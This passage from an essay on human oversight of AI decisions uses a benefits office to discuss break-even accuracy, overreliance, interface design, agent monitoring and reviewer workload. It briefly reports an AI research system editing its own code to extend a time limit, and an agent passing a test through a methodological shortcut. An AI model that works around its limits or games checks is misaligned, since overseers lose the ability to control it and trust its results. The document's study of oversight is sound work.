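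People who are equally accurate can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of two forensic analysts who use different AI systems to identify suspects from digital files. The systems may lead them to require different amounts of evidence, so one analyst might accuse too many people and the other too few, even if they were right equally often.

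### The break-even rule

Signal detection leads to a simple test of whether review improves accuracy. Let p be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong.

1. Without review, the share of correct decisions is 1 − p.
2. With review, the caseworker leaves most correct outputs alone but spoils a share F of them. This leaves (1 − p) × (1 − F).
3. She also corrects a share H of the wrong outputs, which adds H × p.
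4. The net change is therefore H × p − F × (1 − p).

Review helps only if H × p is greater than F × (1 − p).

If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time and she catches 60 per cent of its errors, F must stay below 0.60 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2 per cent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, she corrects 30 of the 50 wrong ones, so she must wrongly change fewer than 30 of the 950 right ones. The limit tightens as the software gets better. With H still at 60 per cent, F must stay below 15 per cent if the software is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but below about 0.6 per cent if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

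Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a trial to which the rule applies, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each. They call the participants physicians, although over a third were final-year medical students. The participants knew the system had scored 96 per cent in earlier tests, but not that its reliability in the trial would fall from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero.

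While the system was 90 per cent reliable, the participants were right only 81 per cent of the time, so their involvement made the results worse. To end up at 81 per cent, they must have rejected between about 10 and 21 per cent of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of its errors they caught. In the final stage, when every recommendation was wrong, their accuracy of 58 per cent means that they overrode 58 per cent of the errors. (The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture at this stage, as an extra sign that something was wrong.)

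Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the system's, but this did not improve their results overall. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. The trial covered one isolated task in a laboratory, and faults in real use may be less severe or come and go.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible tests of successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In their trial, participants failed the first test when the system was good and the second when it was bad. A department that would otherwise let the software decide alone should use the break-even rule, which corresponds to the first test. If a person must make the decision, the department should instead check whether the software makes that person's decisions worse.

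The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but someone might lose her home because of a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful payment costs the department some money. If the department considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful payment, each refusal the caseworker rightly overturns counts five times, and the limit on F rises from 3.2 to about 15.8 per cent.

The rule also assumes that overriding a wrong output produces the right one. This is true of heart sounds that are either normal or abnormal, but the caseworker may replace one wrong award amount with another. If only half of her corrections are right, and the others are no worse than the original mistakes, the limit falls from 3.2 to 1.6 per cent.

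How bad each kind of mistake is also affects how much evidence she should require before overriding a recommendation. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives formulas for the best threshold, which depends on how common the signal is and on the relative benefits and harms of the possible results. If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, each one is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong before she examines it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should override it only when what she finds is more than 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. A payslip showing earnings well below the limit could be strong enough, but a feeling that the applicant sounds honest probably isn't. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful approval, she can override a recommended refusal on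 evidence that is only about four times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong.

The department should work out the software's error rate on the cases she would review. In the earlier example with invented figures, 40 per cent of recommended refusals were wrong among people who had changed jobs. If she caught 60 per cent of these errors, her review would help as long as she overrode fewer than 40 per cent of the correct refusals. She could do much worse than this on job changers and still be more useful there than on claims the software nearly always gets right.

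The values of H and F have to come from the department's own staff because, as *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* notes, nobody can yet give a general estimate of how reliable human overseers are.

For some outputs, people may not agree on what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The difference may count as unfair by the provider's standard, but inviting one more woman would remove it. The overseer or her supervisor often has to judge whether such a result is really unfair. Until someone decides, nobody can say whether an overseer who flags the result has caught an error or raised a false alarm.

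### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human decision even if the caseworker failed the break-even test. They may find it degrading for someone's income to depend on a process in which nobody considers her as an individual. This appeal to dignity has some force, but it supports a human decision only if the caseworker pays attention to the applicant rather than glancing at a score for ten seconds.

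An applicant may also have a claim to be heard. If she missed an appointment because her child was ill, she may want to explain this to someone who can understand what it meant and change the result. In-Mind reports that people tend to think humans are better at considering individual circumstances and easier to persuade, but that these attitudes may change as AI becomes more familiar. The claim to be heard rests on more than people's comfort, because the department has power over the applicant and owes her a chance to answer its reasons before it uses that power against her.

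Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Citizens can vote out a government that sets an unjust earnings limit, and a tribunal can question the official who applied it. This accountability is a good reason for people to set the rules and decide on exceptions, but a weaker reason for a person to apply a clear rule to every claim, since the official who authorised the software can answer for how it applies the rule.

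Sometimes people value doing a task themselves. Shneiderman mentions riding a bicycle, baking and playing with children, activities in which "the goal is in the doing". A parent who reads bedtime stories badly has no reason to have a machine read them instead. A caseworker may also take pride in judging difficult claims, and lose something if software judges them for her. But she does this work for other people, so her satisfaction can't justify many extra mistakes in decisions that affect their income.

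The main reply to all these reasons is that a worse decision also wrongs people. If software alone would wrongly refuse 50 applicants and caseworkers would wrongly refuse 80, the human process denies money to 30 more people who are entitled to it. The department would struggle to justify this to them as respect for their dignity, because being unable to pay the rent is also degrading.

This reply is decisive against a purely symbolic role. In-Mind compares such a role to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays by phone, which only makes the process feel familiar. The reply is weaker when a hearing reveals facts the software didn't have, because listening to the applicant then makes the decision more accurate as well as more respectful.

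When respect and accuracy conflict, the department could tell the applicant how often the software and human decision-makers are wrong, then let her choose between them. She would decide whether to give up some accuracy for a hearing. This works less well if she is desperate for money and picks whichever is faster. It also can't settle questions of legitimacy, because one applicant can't agree on behalf of the public to let software set the rules.

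### Sorting the office's decisions

A department can use the following procedure to allocate its decisions:

1. Divide each claim into questions that one party can settle.
2. For each question, estimate how much harm a mistake would do and whether the office could undo it in time.
3. Measure how often the software, a caseworker and the two together answer correctly. Do this separately for groups that the software may handle badly.
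4. Ask whether the applicant or the public has a claim to a human decision, and whether that claim is strong enough to justify any loss of accuracy.
5. Assign the question, and check that any person who receives it has the knowledge, time and power to answer it.

The benefits office might reach these results:

| Question | Who settles it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new address valid? | Software | The office can quickly correct a mistake |
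| Does a simple claim match the tax record? | Software, up to a fixed sum | It is accurate on such claims, and the cap limits the harm |
| What did someone who changed jobs earn? | Caseworker, from the payslips | The software is often wrong about this group |
| Was there a good reason for missing an appointment? | Caseworker, after hearing the applicant | The applicant has a claim to be heard |
| How high should the earnings limit be? | Legislature | Only the legislature has the authority |

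*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) sorts tasks by risk, complexity and the preferences of the people involved. It would let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks. For complex, high-risk ones, it would put a person in charge and use AI as an "adversarial" critic that challenges her decision. This might suit difficult refusals, where the caseworker would decide from the file and the software would then point out any evidence she had overlooked, such as a payslip. But the department should test the arrangement first, since making participants answer before they saw the AI's recommendation didn't help in the heart-sound trial.

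Afroogh and colleagues also claim that people are never justified in working entirely without AI, but they cite research by Dai and Singh that conflicts with this. Dai and Singh concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients and give a second opinion on high-risk ones, but that doctors should sometimes not use it at all for patients in between, whose cases are the most uncertain. The benefits department should likewise be willing to make some decisions without the software.

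### How people divide work with AI now

People who use a chatbot on their own account can decide how much to hand over to it. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied how they do this, using the Human Agency Scale that Shao and others proposed in 2025. At level 1 the AI acts alone, at level 2 it needs minimal human input, and at level 3 the person and the AI are equal partners. At level 4 the person leads and the AI assists, and at level 5 the person has complete control.

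The data came from 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, in April and May 2026. About 72 per cent of the conversations that received a rating were at level 4, and only 18.2 per cent were at levels 1 and 2. People handed over the most when they wanted a document in a particular form, and much less when they wanted advice:

| Task | Share of conversations at levels 1 and 2 |
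|---|---|
| Creating presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting documents to another format | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

The task alone didn't determine how much people handed over, since conversations about nearly every kind of task ranged across the whole scale.

Among conversations with a task to assess, 44 per cent were consequential, meaning for instance that a mistake would affect outsiders or be hard to undo, and another 12 per cent had even higher stakes. People used the AI's output unchanged in 21 per cent of the least important tasks and 13 per cent of the highest-stakes ones. But they substantially reworked it in 52 per cent of the highest-stakes tasks, compared with 60 per cent of the consequential ones. In the highest-stakes tasks, they more often asked only for explanations. Shao and colleagues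 worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. Alternatively, people facing a difficult legal or financial decision may sensibly try to understand the answer before they change anything.

A language model assigned the ratings. The researchers had refined its instructions for each category on ten sample conversations until its labels matched their own, which is a small test for such a large study. They also couldn't see what people did with the output after the conversation ended.

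Leading a conversation is also different from determining its result. Someone who asks for a contract and requests three changes directs the work but may not notice that an important clause is missing. The scale combines these forms of influence in a single number, so it shares some of the weakness of the ten levels of automation.

The high share at level 4 is also a poor guide to what will happen in an office. The people in the sample chose to use a chatbot and could question it for as long as they liked, whereas the caseworker has a queue and receives finished letters. If she only clicks to approve them, she is probably at level 2. The sample also excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent products for longer tasks, in which people may leave much more to the AI.

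## Designing the interface so that the operator can judge and intervene

Once the department has decided that a caseworker should settle a question, such as what someone who changed jobs really earned, it has to give her a screen that lets her do so. Designers choose what she sees and when, which answers she can give and how she can intervene. Nearly every choice that helps her judge also takes some of her time, so the department needs evidence that each one works.

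### What the screen shows

In *Coactive Design* (2014), a paper on people and robots working together, Matthew Johnson and colleagues argue that a machine that shares work with people should be observable, predictable and directable. It is observable if people can see its status, intentions and knowledge. For example, the caseworker can see that the benefits software has read both payslips but not the applicant's letter. It is predictable if people can rely on it when they plan their own actions, for example because the software treats the same claim the same way on Monday and Friday. It is directable if people can change what it does, as when the caseworker tells the software to ignore a duplicate payslip and recalculate. Observability and predictability improve her knowledge, and directability gives her causal power.

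Newer AI systems are especially hard to make predictable. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) note in *Human control of AI systems* that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, may respond differently to the same request, so operators have trouble telling normal behaviour from a fault. These models are also poor at identifying tasks they can't do, so a department has to discover their limits by testing.

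Many designers show a confidence score instead. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which such a score helped people adjust how far they trusted a model. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average across many experiments. A score of 87 per cent may make the caseworker a little more doubtful, but she can't tell from it what to check. With a specific warning, such as the one about people who have changed jobs, she knows to check the payslips, but such warnings take more work because someone has to keep finding out where the software fails.

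The screen should also show evidence against the recommendation, since the caseworker can't contest a refusal without some reason to think it might be wrong. Explanations usually support the answer the system has already chosen. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, argues that a supportive explanation shown early gives one hypothesis an advantage, while a contrastive explanation, which compares the answer with a plausible alternative, encourages people to look for evidence that would distinguish them. Some experiments are consistent with this. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that people are more likely to question an AI's decision if its visual and written explanations conflict. For a refusal, the department could display the earnings total beside the two payslips with overlapping dates, in the same size of type.

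### Why explanations can increase reliance without improving judgement

It seems natural that people who know a system's reasons will judge its advice better. To test this, researchers have to separate how well people detect wrong advice from how readily they follow advice in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore adopts a definition under which people rely on AI appropriately only if they can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

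In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants received predictions with explanations of varying persuasiveness from a language model. The explanations made them follow the predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Participants took longer to decide, and their decisions were no more accurate on average.

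*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured this pattern more precisely. The study used an AI that gave correct advice in 75 per cent of cases and presented its advice in several forms. Across the forms, when participants followed one percentage point more of the correct advice, they rejected 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. That figure would have been 1 if they had agreed with the AI more often regardless of whether it was right, so almost all of the effect was extra agreement.

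Following advice more often can still raise accuracy when the advice is usually right. In this experiment, each additional percentage point of correct advice that participants followed would raise overall accuracy by about half a point. But a department could get that benefit more simply by letting the software decide. Participants' overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, so this group would have done better without the power to override.

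One reason explanations have this effect is that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Another is that checking an explanation can take as much work as doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer was easier than working it out.

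This suggests judging any explanation on the caseworker's screen by whether it makes the recommendation quicker to check. A paragraph stating that the applicant's income "appears to exceed the applicable limit" doesn't help her check it. If the screen instead shows that the total includes £900 from each of two payslips, with a link to both, she can see in seconds that they cover the same fortnight. *AI Watchdog* also describes a data analysis tool that divided the work into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which made the result easier to verify and steer.

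### Whose judgement comes first

If the recommendation influences how the caseworker reads the file, the department could hide it until she has decided. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), which made these functions well known in research on AI, found in an experiment that they reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and those with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited disproportionately.

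A recent randomised trial shows more clearly what judging first can do. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) recruited 240 student teachers at a Chinese university. For each classroom problem described to them, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise their answer, a second saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Half of the 12 recommendations were deliberately misleading. The table shows how often the final plan and reason both matched the experts' answer.

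| Recommendation | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was misleading, students who saw it before judging for themselves copied it completely 46.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent for those who judged first. In these cases, students who saw the advice first did worse than students who had no AI, while those who judged first did about as well as that group.

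The small difference under correct advice could easily be due to chance, but the trial was not large enough to rule out a substantial loss of accuracy. Even a small loss would matter in an office where the software is usually right. If judging first really lowered accuracy by one percentage point when the advice was correct and raised it by 16.2 points when the advice was misleading, it would improve overall accuracy only where more than about 6 per cent of the advice was wrong. The trial also used written scenarios, and the same experts set the right answers and reviewed the AI's advice.

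Judging first might have a drawback, because people become attached to their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which one of 27 participants had initially disagreed with an AI. Each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, even after accounting for whether the AI and the participant were right. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it suggests that a confident caseworker may stick with her first answer even when it is wrong.

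Other trials found no benefit, including Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people low in need for cognition, so a department can't assume that a forcing function will help its least attentive staff.

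Forcing functions can also be questions. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, and some of the plans and drafts contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan. A second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who considered alternatives, although participants rated the exercise on alternatives more helpful.

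The paper's results don't show that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance, although the paper presents it as the most effective way to do so. The overreliance rate among people who did the exercise was not significantly different from the control group's. In a model that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, they even had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the control group. The safest conclusion is that the wording of a prompt matters, and that a sensible-sounding prompt may not help.

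A department might still try questions that prompt the caseworker to reflect without telling her what to do. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests asking what evidence would distinguish the AI's answer from the strongest alternative, and what observation would show that the AI was wrong. For a refusal, the screen could show the question, "Which document would show that this applicant is under the limit?" This would give her something to look for. *First Impressions* cites one encouraging result, in which guided reflection combined with explanations reduced overreliance and made predictions about diabetes more accurate. To save time, the department could ask such questions only about refusals, or only where the software is known to be weak.

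It could also keep the two judgements separate and combine them afterwards, so that neither influences the other. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours this approach and reports that "independent aggregation boosts human-AI accuracy". In the benefits office, the caseworker and the software could each calculate an applicant's earnings, and a second caseworker could examine any large difference. This doubles the work on some claims, and the department would need a rule for which answer prevails.

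### Offering several answers

A single recommendation hides how close the decision was. One alternative is a prediction set, a short list of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. The usual method for producing such sets is conformal prediction, which works as follows for a rate of 90 per cent:

1. The department takes 99 past claims for which it knows the right answer.
2. For each claim, it records how unlikely the software considered the right answer. If the software gave that answer a probability of 70 per cent, the score is 0.30.
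3. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new claim, the software lists every answer with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every answer it considers at least 15 per cent likely.

If the new claim is like the old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right answer on the list. This guarantee doesn't require the software's probabilities to be accurate, although poor ones make the lists longer.

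The table shows the result for three invented claims.

| Claim | Full award | Reduced award | No award | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 7% | 3% | Full award |
| B | 5% | 40% | 55% | Reduced award or no award |
| C | 30% | 36% | 34% | All three |

For claim B, ordinary software would recommend a refusal. With the set, the caseworker knows she has to work out whether the applicant qualifies for a reduced award. For claim C, the set shows that the software can't help much, so she should start from the documents.

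The 90 per cent rate is an average over all claims, and the rate for one group may be much lower. If one claimant in ten has recently changed jobs, the overall rate could be 90 per cent even though the sets contain the right answer for only 60 per cent of job changers and about 93 per cent of everyone else. The department could calibrate the sets separately for job changers if it had enough past claims. It would also have to recalibrate them if the law changed, because new claims would no longer resemble the old ones. Since the right answer will sometimes be missing from the set, the caseworker must be able to choose an answer outside it.

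Nobody yet knows how well people use these lists. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that research has concentrated on guaranteeing that a list contains the right answer, while a decision-maker may care more about avoiding serious mistakes. A list that leaves out "full award" in one case in ten may be unacceptable if someone loses her home as a result. Lists can also help decide who should handle a case. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) proposes a method for using them to select human experts. An office could send a claim to its medical adviser when the choice between the listed answers depends on a diagnosis.

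### Stopping, correcting, undoing and handing over

The caseworker's controls have to affect the decision and let her correct individual parts of the recommendation. If she can only accept or reject all of it, she may have to reject a correct assessment of someone's rent to fix a mistake about wages.

In *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, Bhatt and Mayer (2026) propose that people should be able to accept, reject or modify an AI's suggestion at any time. In one of their scenarios, a warehouse worker tells a robot to "stop there" while looking at a spot two metres away. A display shows how the robot has interpreted the worker's words and gaze, and that it will stop at 1.5 metres. The worker says "1m instead", and the robot changes its plan and confirms the change aloud. Without the confirmation, the worker wouldn't know whether the correction had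 worked.

Bhatt and Mayer haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that an explanation may arrive too late in a fast-moving warehouse. They also propose that the robot learn from corrections. This could save a worker from repeating the same correction, but in the benefits office it might turn one caseworker's exception into a rule for every claimant. The department should be able to correct a single claim without retraining the software, and a person should review any wider change.

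A decision is easiest to undo before anyone feels its effects. The department could hold each refusal letter for a day, during which the caseworker can withdraw it without an appeal. A day's delay does little harm to a refused applicant, but delaying a payment by a day could leave someone without money for food. The department should therefore hold only the refusals, and accept that it may have to recover some payments.

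When software hands a decision to a person, she needs enough time to take it over. In the original wording of level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which Tsamados and colleagues reproduce, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". This is more demanding than the later wording, "limited time to veto", because she must have time to notice the message, understand the situation, decide and act. If twelve refusals appear at four o'clock, each takes twenty minutes to review and the letters go out at five, she has one hour for four hours' work.

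She also needs to know what the software was doing when it stopped. Tsamados and colleagues give the example of the crew of the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris that crashed in 2009, who couldn't work out why their systems had failed or how to respond. A caseworker who sees only "manual review required" is in a similar position, though with less at stake. The handover should show which steps the software has finished, which fact it couldn't establish and when the decision takes effect.

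### Overseeing an agent that takes many steps

An AI agent is harder to oversee because the user leaves it to decide how to do the task. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how failures can arise when an agent turns a goal into a plan and when it carries out the plan. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. People can steer an agent before it starts, monitor it while it works or audit it afterwards, and the laboratory's experience shows how much effort each takes.

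Steering includes setting limits, such as which files an agent may open, and giving it guidance. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt stated the goal, the data and the desired output, and left the agent to work out the method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but was more expensive to run with the maximal one. The longer prompt also takes more work to write, and an operator who must spell out every step saves little by delegating.

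Agents can also work around limits. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A department that forbids an agent to send refusals should therefore enforce the rule outside the agent, by giving it no access to the mailing system.

People who monitor an agent can intervene before a small mistake spreads, but they have to understand what it is doing as fast as it works. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few cues that people can act on instead of a complete log. Ryo, the laboratory's lead researcher, used such a cue to check an analysis of how fruit flies walk. A fly's left and right front legs move alternately, so he plotted the positions of both. If the two lines didn't alternate, he knew at once that something had gone wrong earlier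 in the analysis.

An error can go unnoticed even with a good cue. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The researchers examined the agents' work after each run, not live, so the case illustrates what makes a cue useful but doesn't show that people can respond to one in time.

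Auditing an agent's method can reveal faults that don't show in its result. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the answer passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the procedure.

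Such reviews can be laborious. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. An agent's summary of its reasoning is not a reliable substitute for reading the messages, because it may be incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it.

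If the benefits office used an agent to request missing documents, calculate earnings and draft letters, the office would need controls before, during and after the agent's work, as it does with its existing software.

| Form of oversight | In the benefits office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Tell the agent to compare payslip dates, and block it from sending refusals | Someone has to foresee the problem |
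| Monitoring | Pause the agent if the same employer's wages appear twice in one week | The caseworker has to notice and understand the cue in time |
| Auditing | Trace a sample of earnings totals back to the payslips | The letter may already have gone out |

The laboratory's cases come from one team of experts who knew what a correct analysis looked like. Passi and Singh don't measure how many errors each practice catches, so their fieldwork is better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how well it works.

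### From supervision to teaming

All these designs assume that the person supervises and the machine does the work. Tsamados and colleagues, who draw mainly on examples from defence, argue that this arrangement suits foundation models badly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A supervisor plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it and intervenes when something goes wrong. This is "negative control", because she acts mainly to correct failures.
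2. She can do this only if she stays aware of the situation and can recognise abnormal behaviour.
3. Foundation models process too much information too quickly for her to follow, and behave too unpredictably for anyone to specify every necessary intervention beforehand.
4. These models also depend on people to prompt them, check their outputs and try again, so people already take part throughout the work.
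5. Control should therefore come from this continuing collaboration. Tsamados and colleagues call this "positive control", because the person helps to shape what the system does as well as correcting it.

For such a team to work, they say, its members need a shared understanding of the task, their roles and each other's limits. Members also need to communicate in both directions, for example by giving notice before acting. Each must be able to commit to an agreed action, so that the others notice if it deviates. Over time, the team should develop conventions that make its members easier to predict.

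Much of this is good advice even if, as Köhler holds, people use AI systems as instruments. If the benefits software commits to using only payslips from the current month, an older payslip in its calculation is an obvious warning sign. The overall case for teaming is much less certain. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 empirical studies, most of them laboratory studies using simulations or games, such as searching for victims in a virtual disaster. They accept that researchers have rarely tested such teams in real work. Shared understanding is also hardest to achieve with the models that are supposed to make teaming necessary, because it is hard to interpret how they represent a task.

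A more basic doubt is that teaming makes it unclear who is in charge. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that critics such as Shneiderman fear teaming could weaken human oversight and control. Xu considers the concern valid but would allow teaming if people keep the leading role and ultimate authority.

That condition is too vague, because a caseworker who approves finished letters already formally has ultimate authority. The risk is greatest where team members reallocate tasks as they work, which Tsamados and colleagues consider an advantage. Suppose the software normally leaves missed appointments to the caseworker, but starts judging applicants' excuses when her queue grows. She and her manager might not notice that the software is making decisions that applicants are entitled to have a person make. The department could let the software do more of the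 searching and calculating when she is busy, but require her explicit agreement before it decides a question assigned to her. The claim's record should show who decided each question.

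## Designing the job and meeting the legal duties

A caseworker with a well-designed screen may still be unable to use it properly, because her managers decide how many claims she receives and what happens if she disagrees with the software. Polish job centres had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019, when they used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Client advisers had the authority to change someone's category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

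The case appears in *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. The paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and gives an example of each.

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
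| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed an algorithm's estimate of whether a suspect would reoffend |
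| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change how an algorithm set school exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system |
| Operators have suitable means of overriding | Polish advisers could change categories only in theory |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
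| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Many cancer doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge IBM Watson's recommendations |
| Operators know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver in the Uber crash was watching a television show |
| Operators have suitable intentions | Australian officials sent out automated debt notices without proper review |

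These cases are all failures, so they show that each assumption can be false but not how often it is. The Australian case, known as Robodebt, is especially relevant to job design. The system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management's targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The Supervisor's paper treats this as a problem with the operators' intentions, but more conscientious officials would have faced the same targets.

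The paper also restates the four conditions for effective oversight, but replaces self-control with "agency", which it explains as the ability to override the system when appropriate. This ability is largely covered by the condition that operators need a means of overriding, and the change leaves tiredness and boredom off the list. A department that followed this list could give a caseworker every power she needs and still assign her a twelve-hour shift.

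### Workload and the capacity to review

Detailed evidence about workload comes from software companies, where AI tools can write code faster than people can check it. Developers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company, using data on 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed requests per engineer within a year.

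| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Requests that received an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI probably caused much of the increase in output. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more requests when they started using the tools, and the gain grew with heavier use. But developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

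The company's requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. People reviewed more code in total, but the number of requests they left unreviewed grew roughly ninefold. For every 100 requests the company handled before, people left 11 unreviewed. It later handled about 310 in the same time, and people left about 99 unreviewed.

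The study shows that an organisation can reach an output target while its human review becomes thinner, without the target figure revealing it. It doesn't show how much a person can properly review. He and colleagues didn't measure how carefully anyone read a request, and some reviewers may have approved code without comment because an automated reviewer had already caught the mistakes. The share of requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses defects that nobody has noticed. A steady reversal rate would be even less reassuring in the benefits office, where a wrongly refused claimant may give up.

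This was also only one company, with unusually generous budgets for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described having more code than they could review, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. The same paper quotes instructions that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." StrongDM states its policy openly, but a department that doubles the number of claims and keeps the approval button may be abandoning review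 without admitting it.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. If a refusal takes twenty minutes to review, the benefits software should send each caseworker no more than twenty-four a day. The rest would wait or go to a colleague. Waiting harms claimants too, but the department can see a growing queue and has a reason to hire someone. Herrmann (2024) suggests in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* that teams can also reduce the strain of oversight if they are free to vary how they work. For example, two caseworkers could take turns handling the claims with warnings.

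### Authority and protection for those who override

In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues for keeping "the organization in the loop" as well as the individual. Managers have to allow time for checking AI output and prepare staff to reject or adjust it. Staff need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge the AI. Anyone affected by an override should also be able to understand it. For example, if a factory worker dismisses an alarm, the service team needs to know why.

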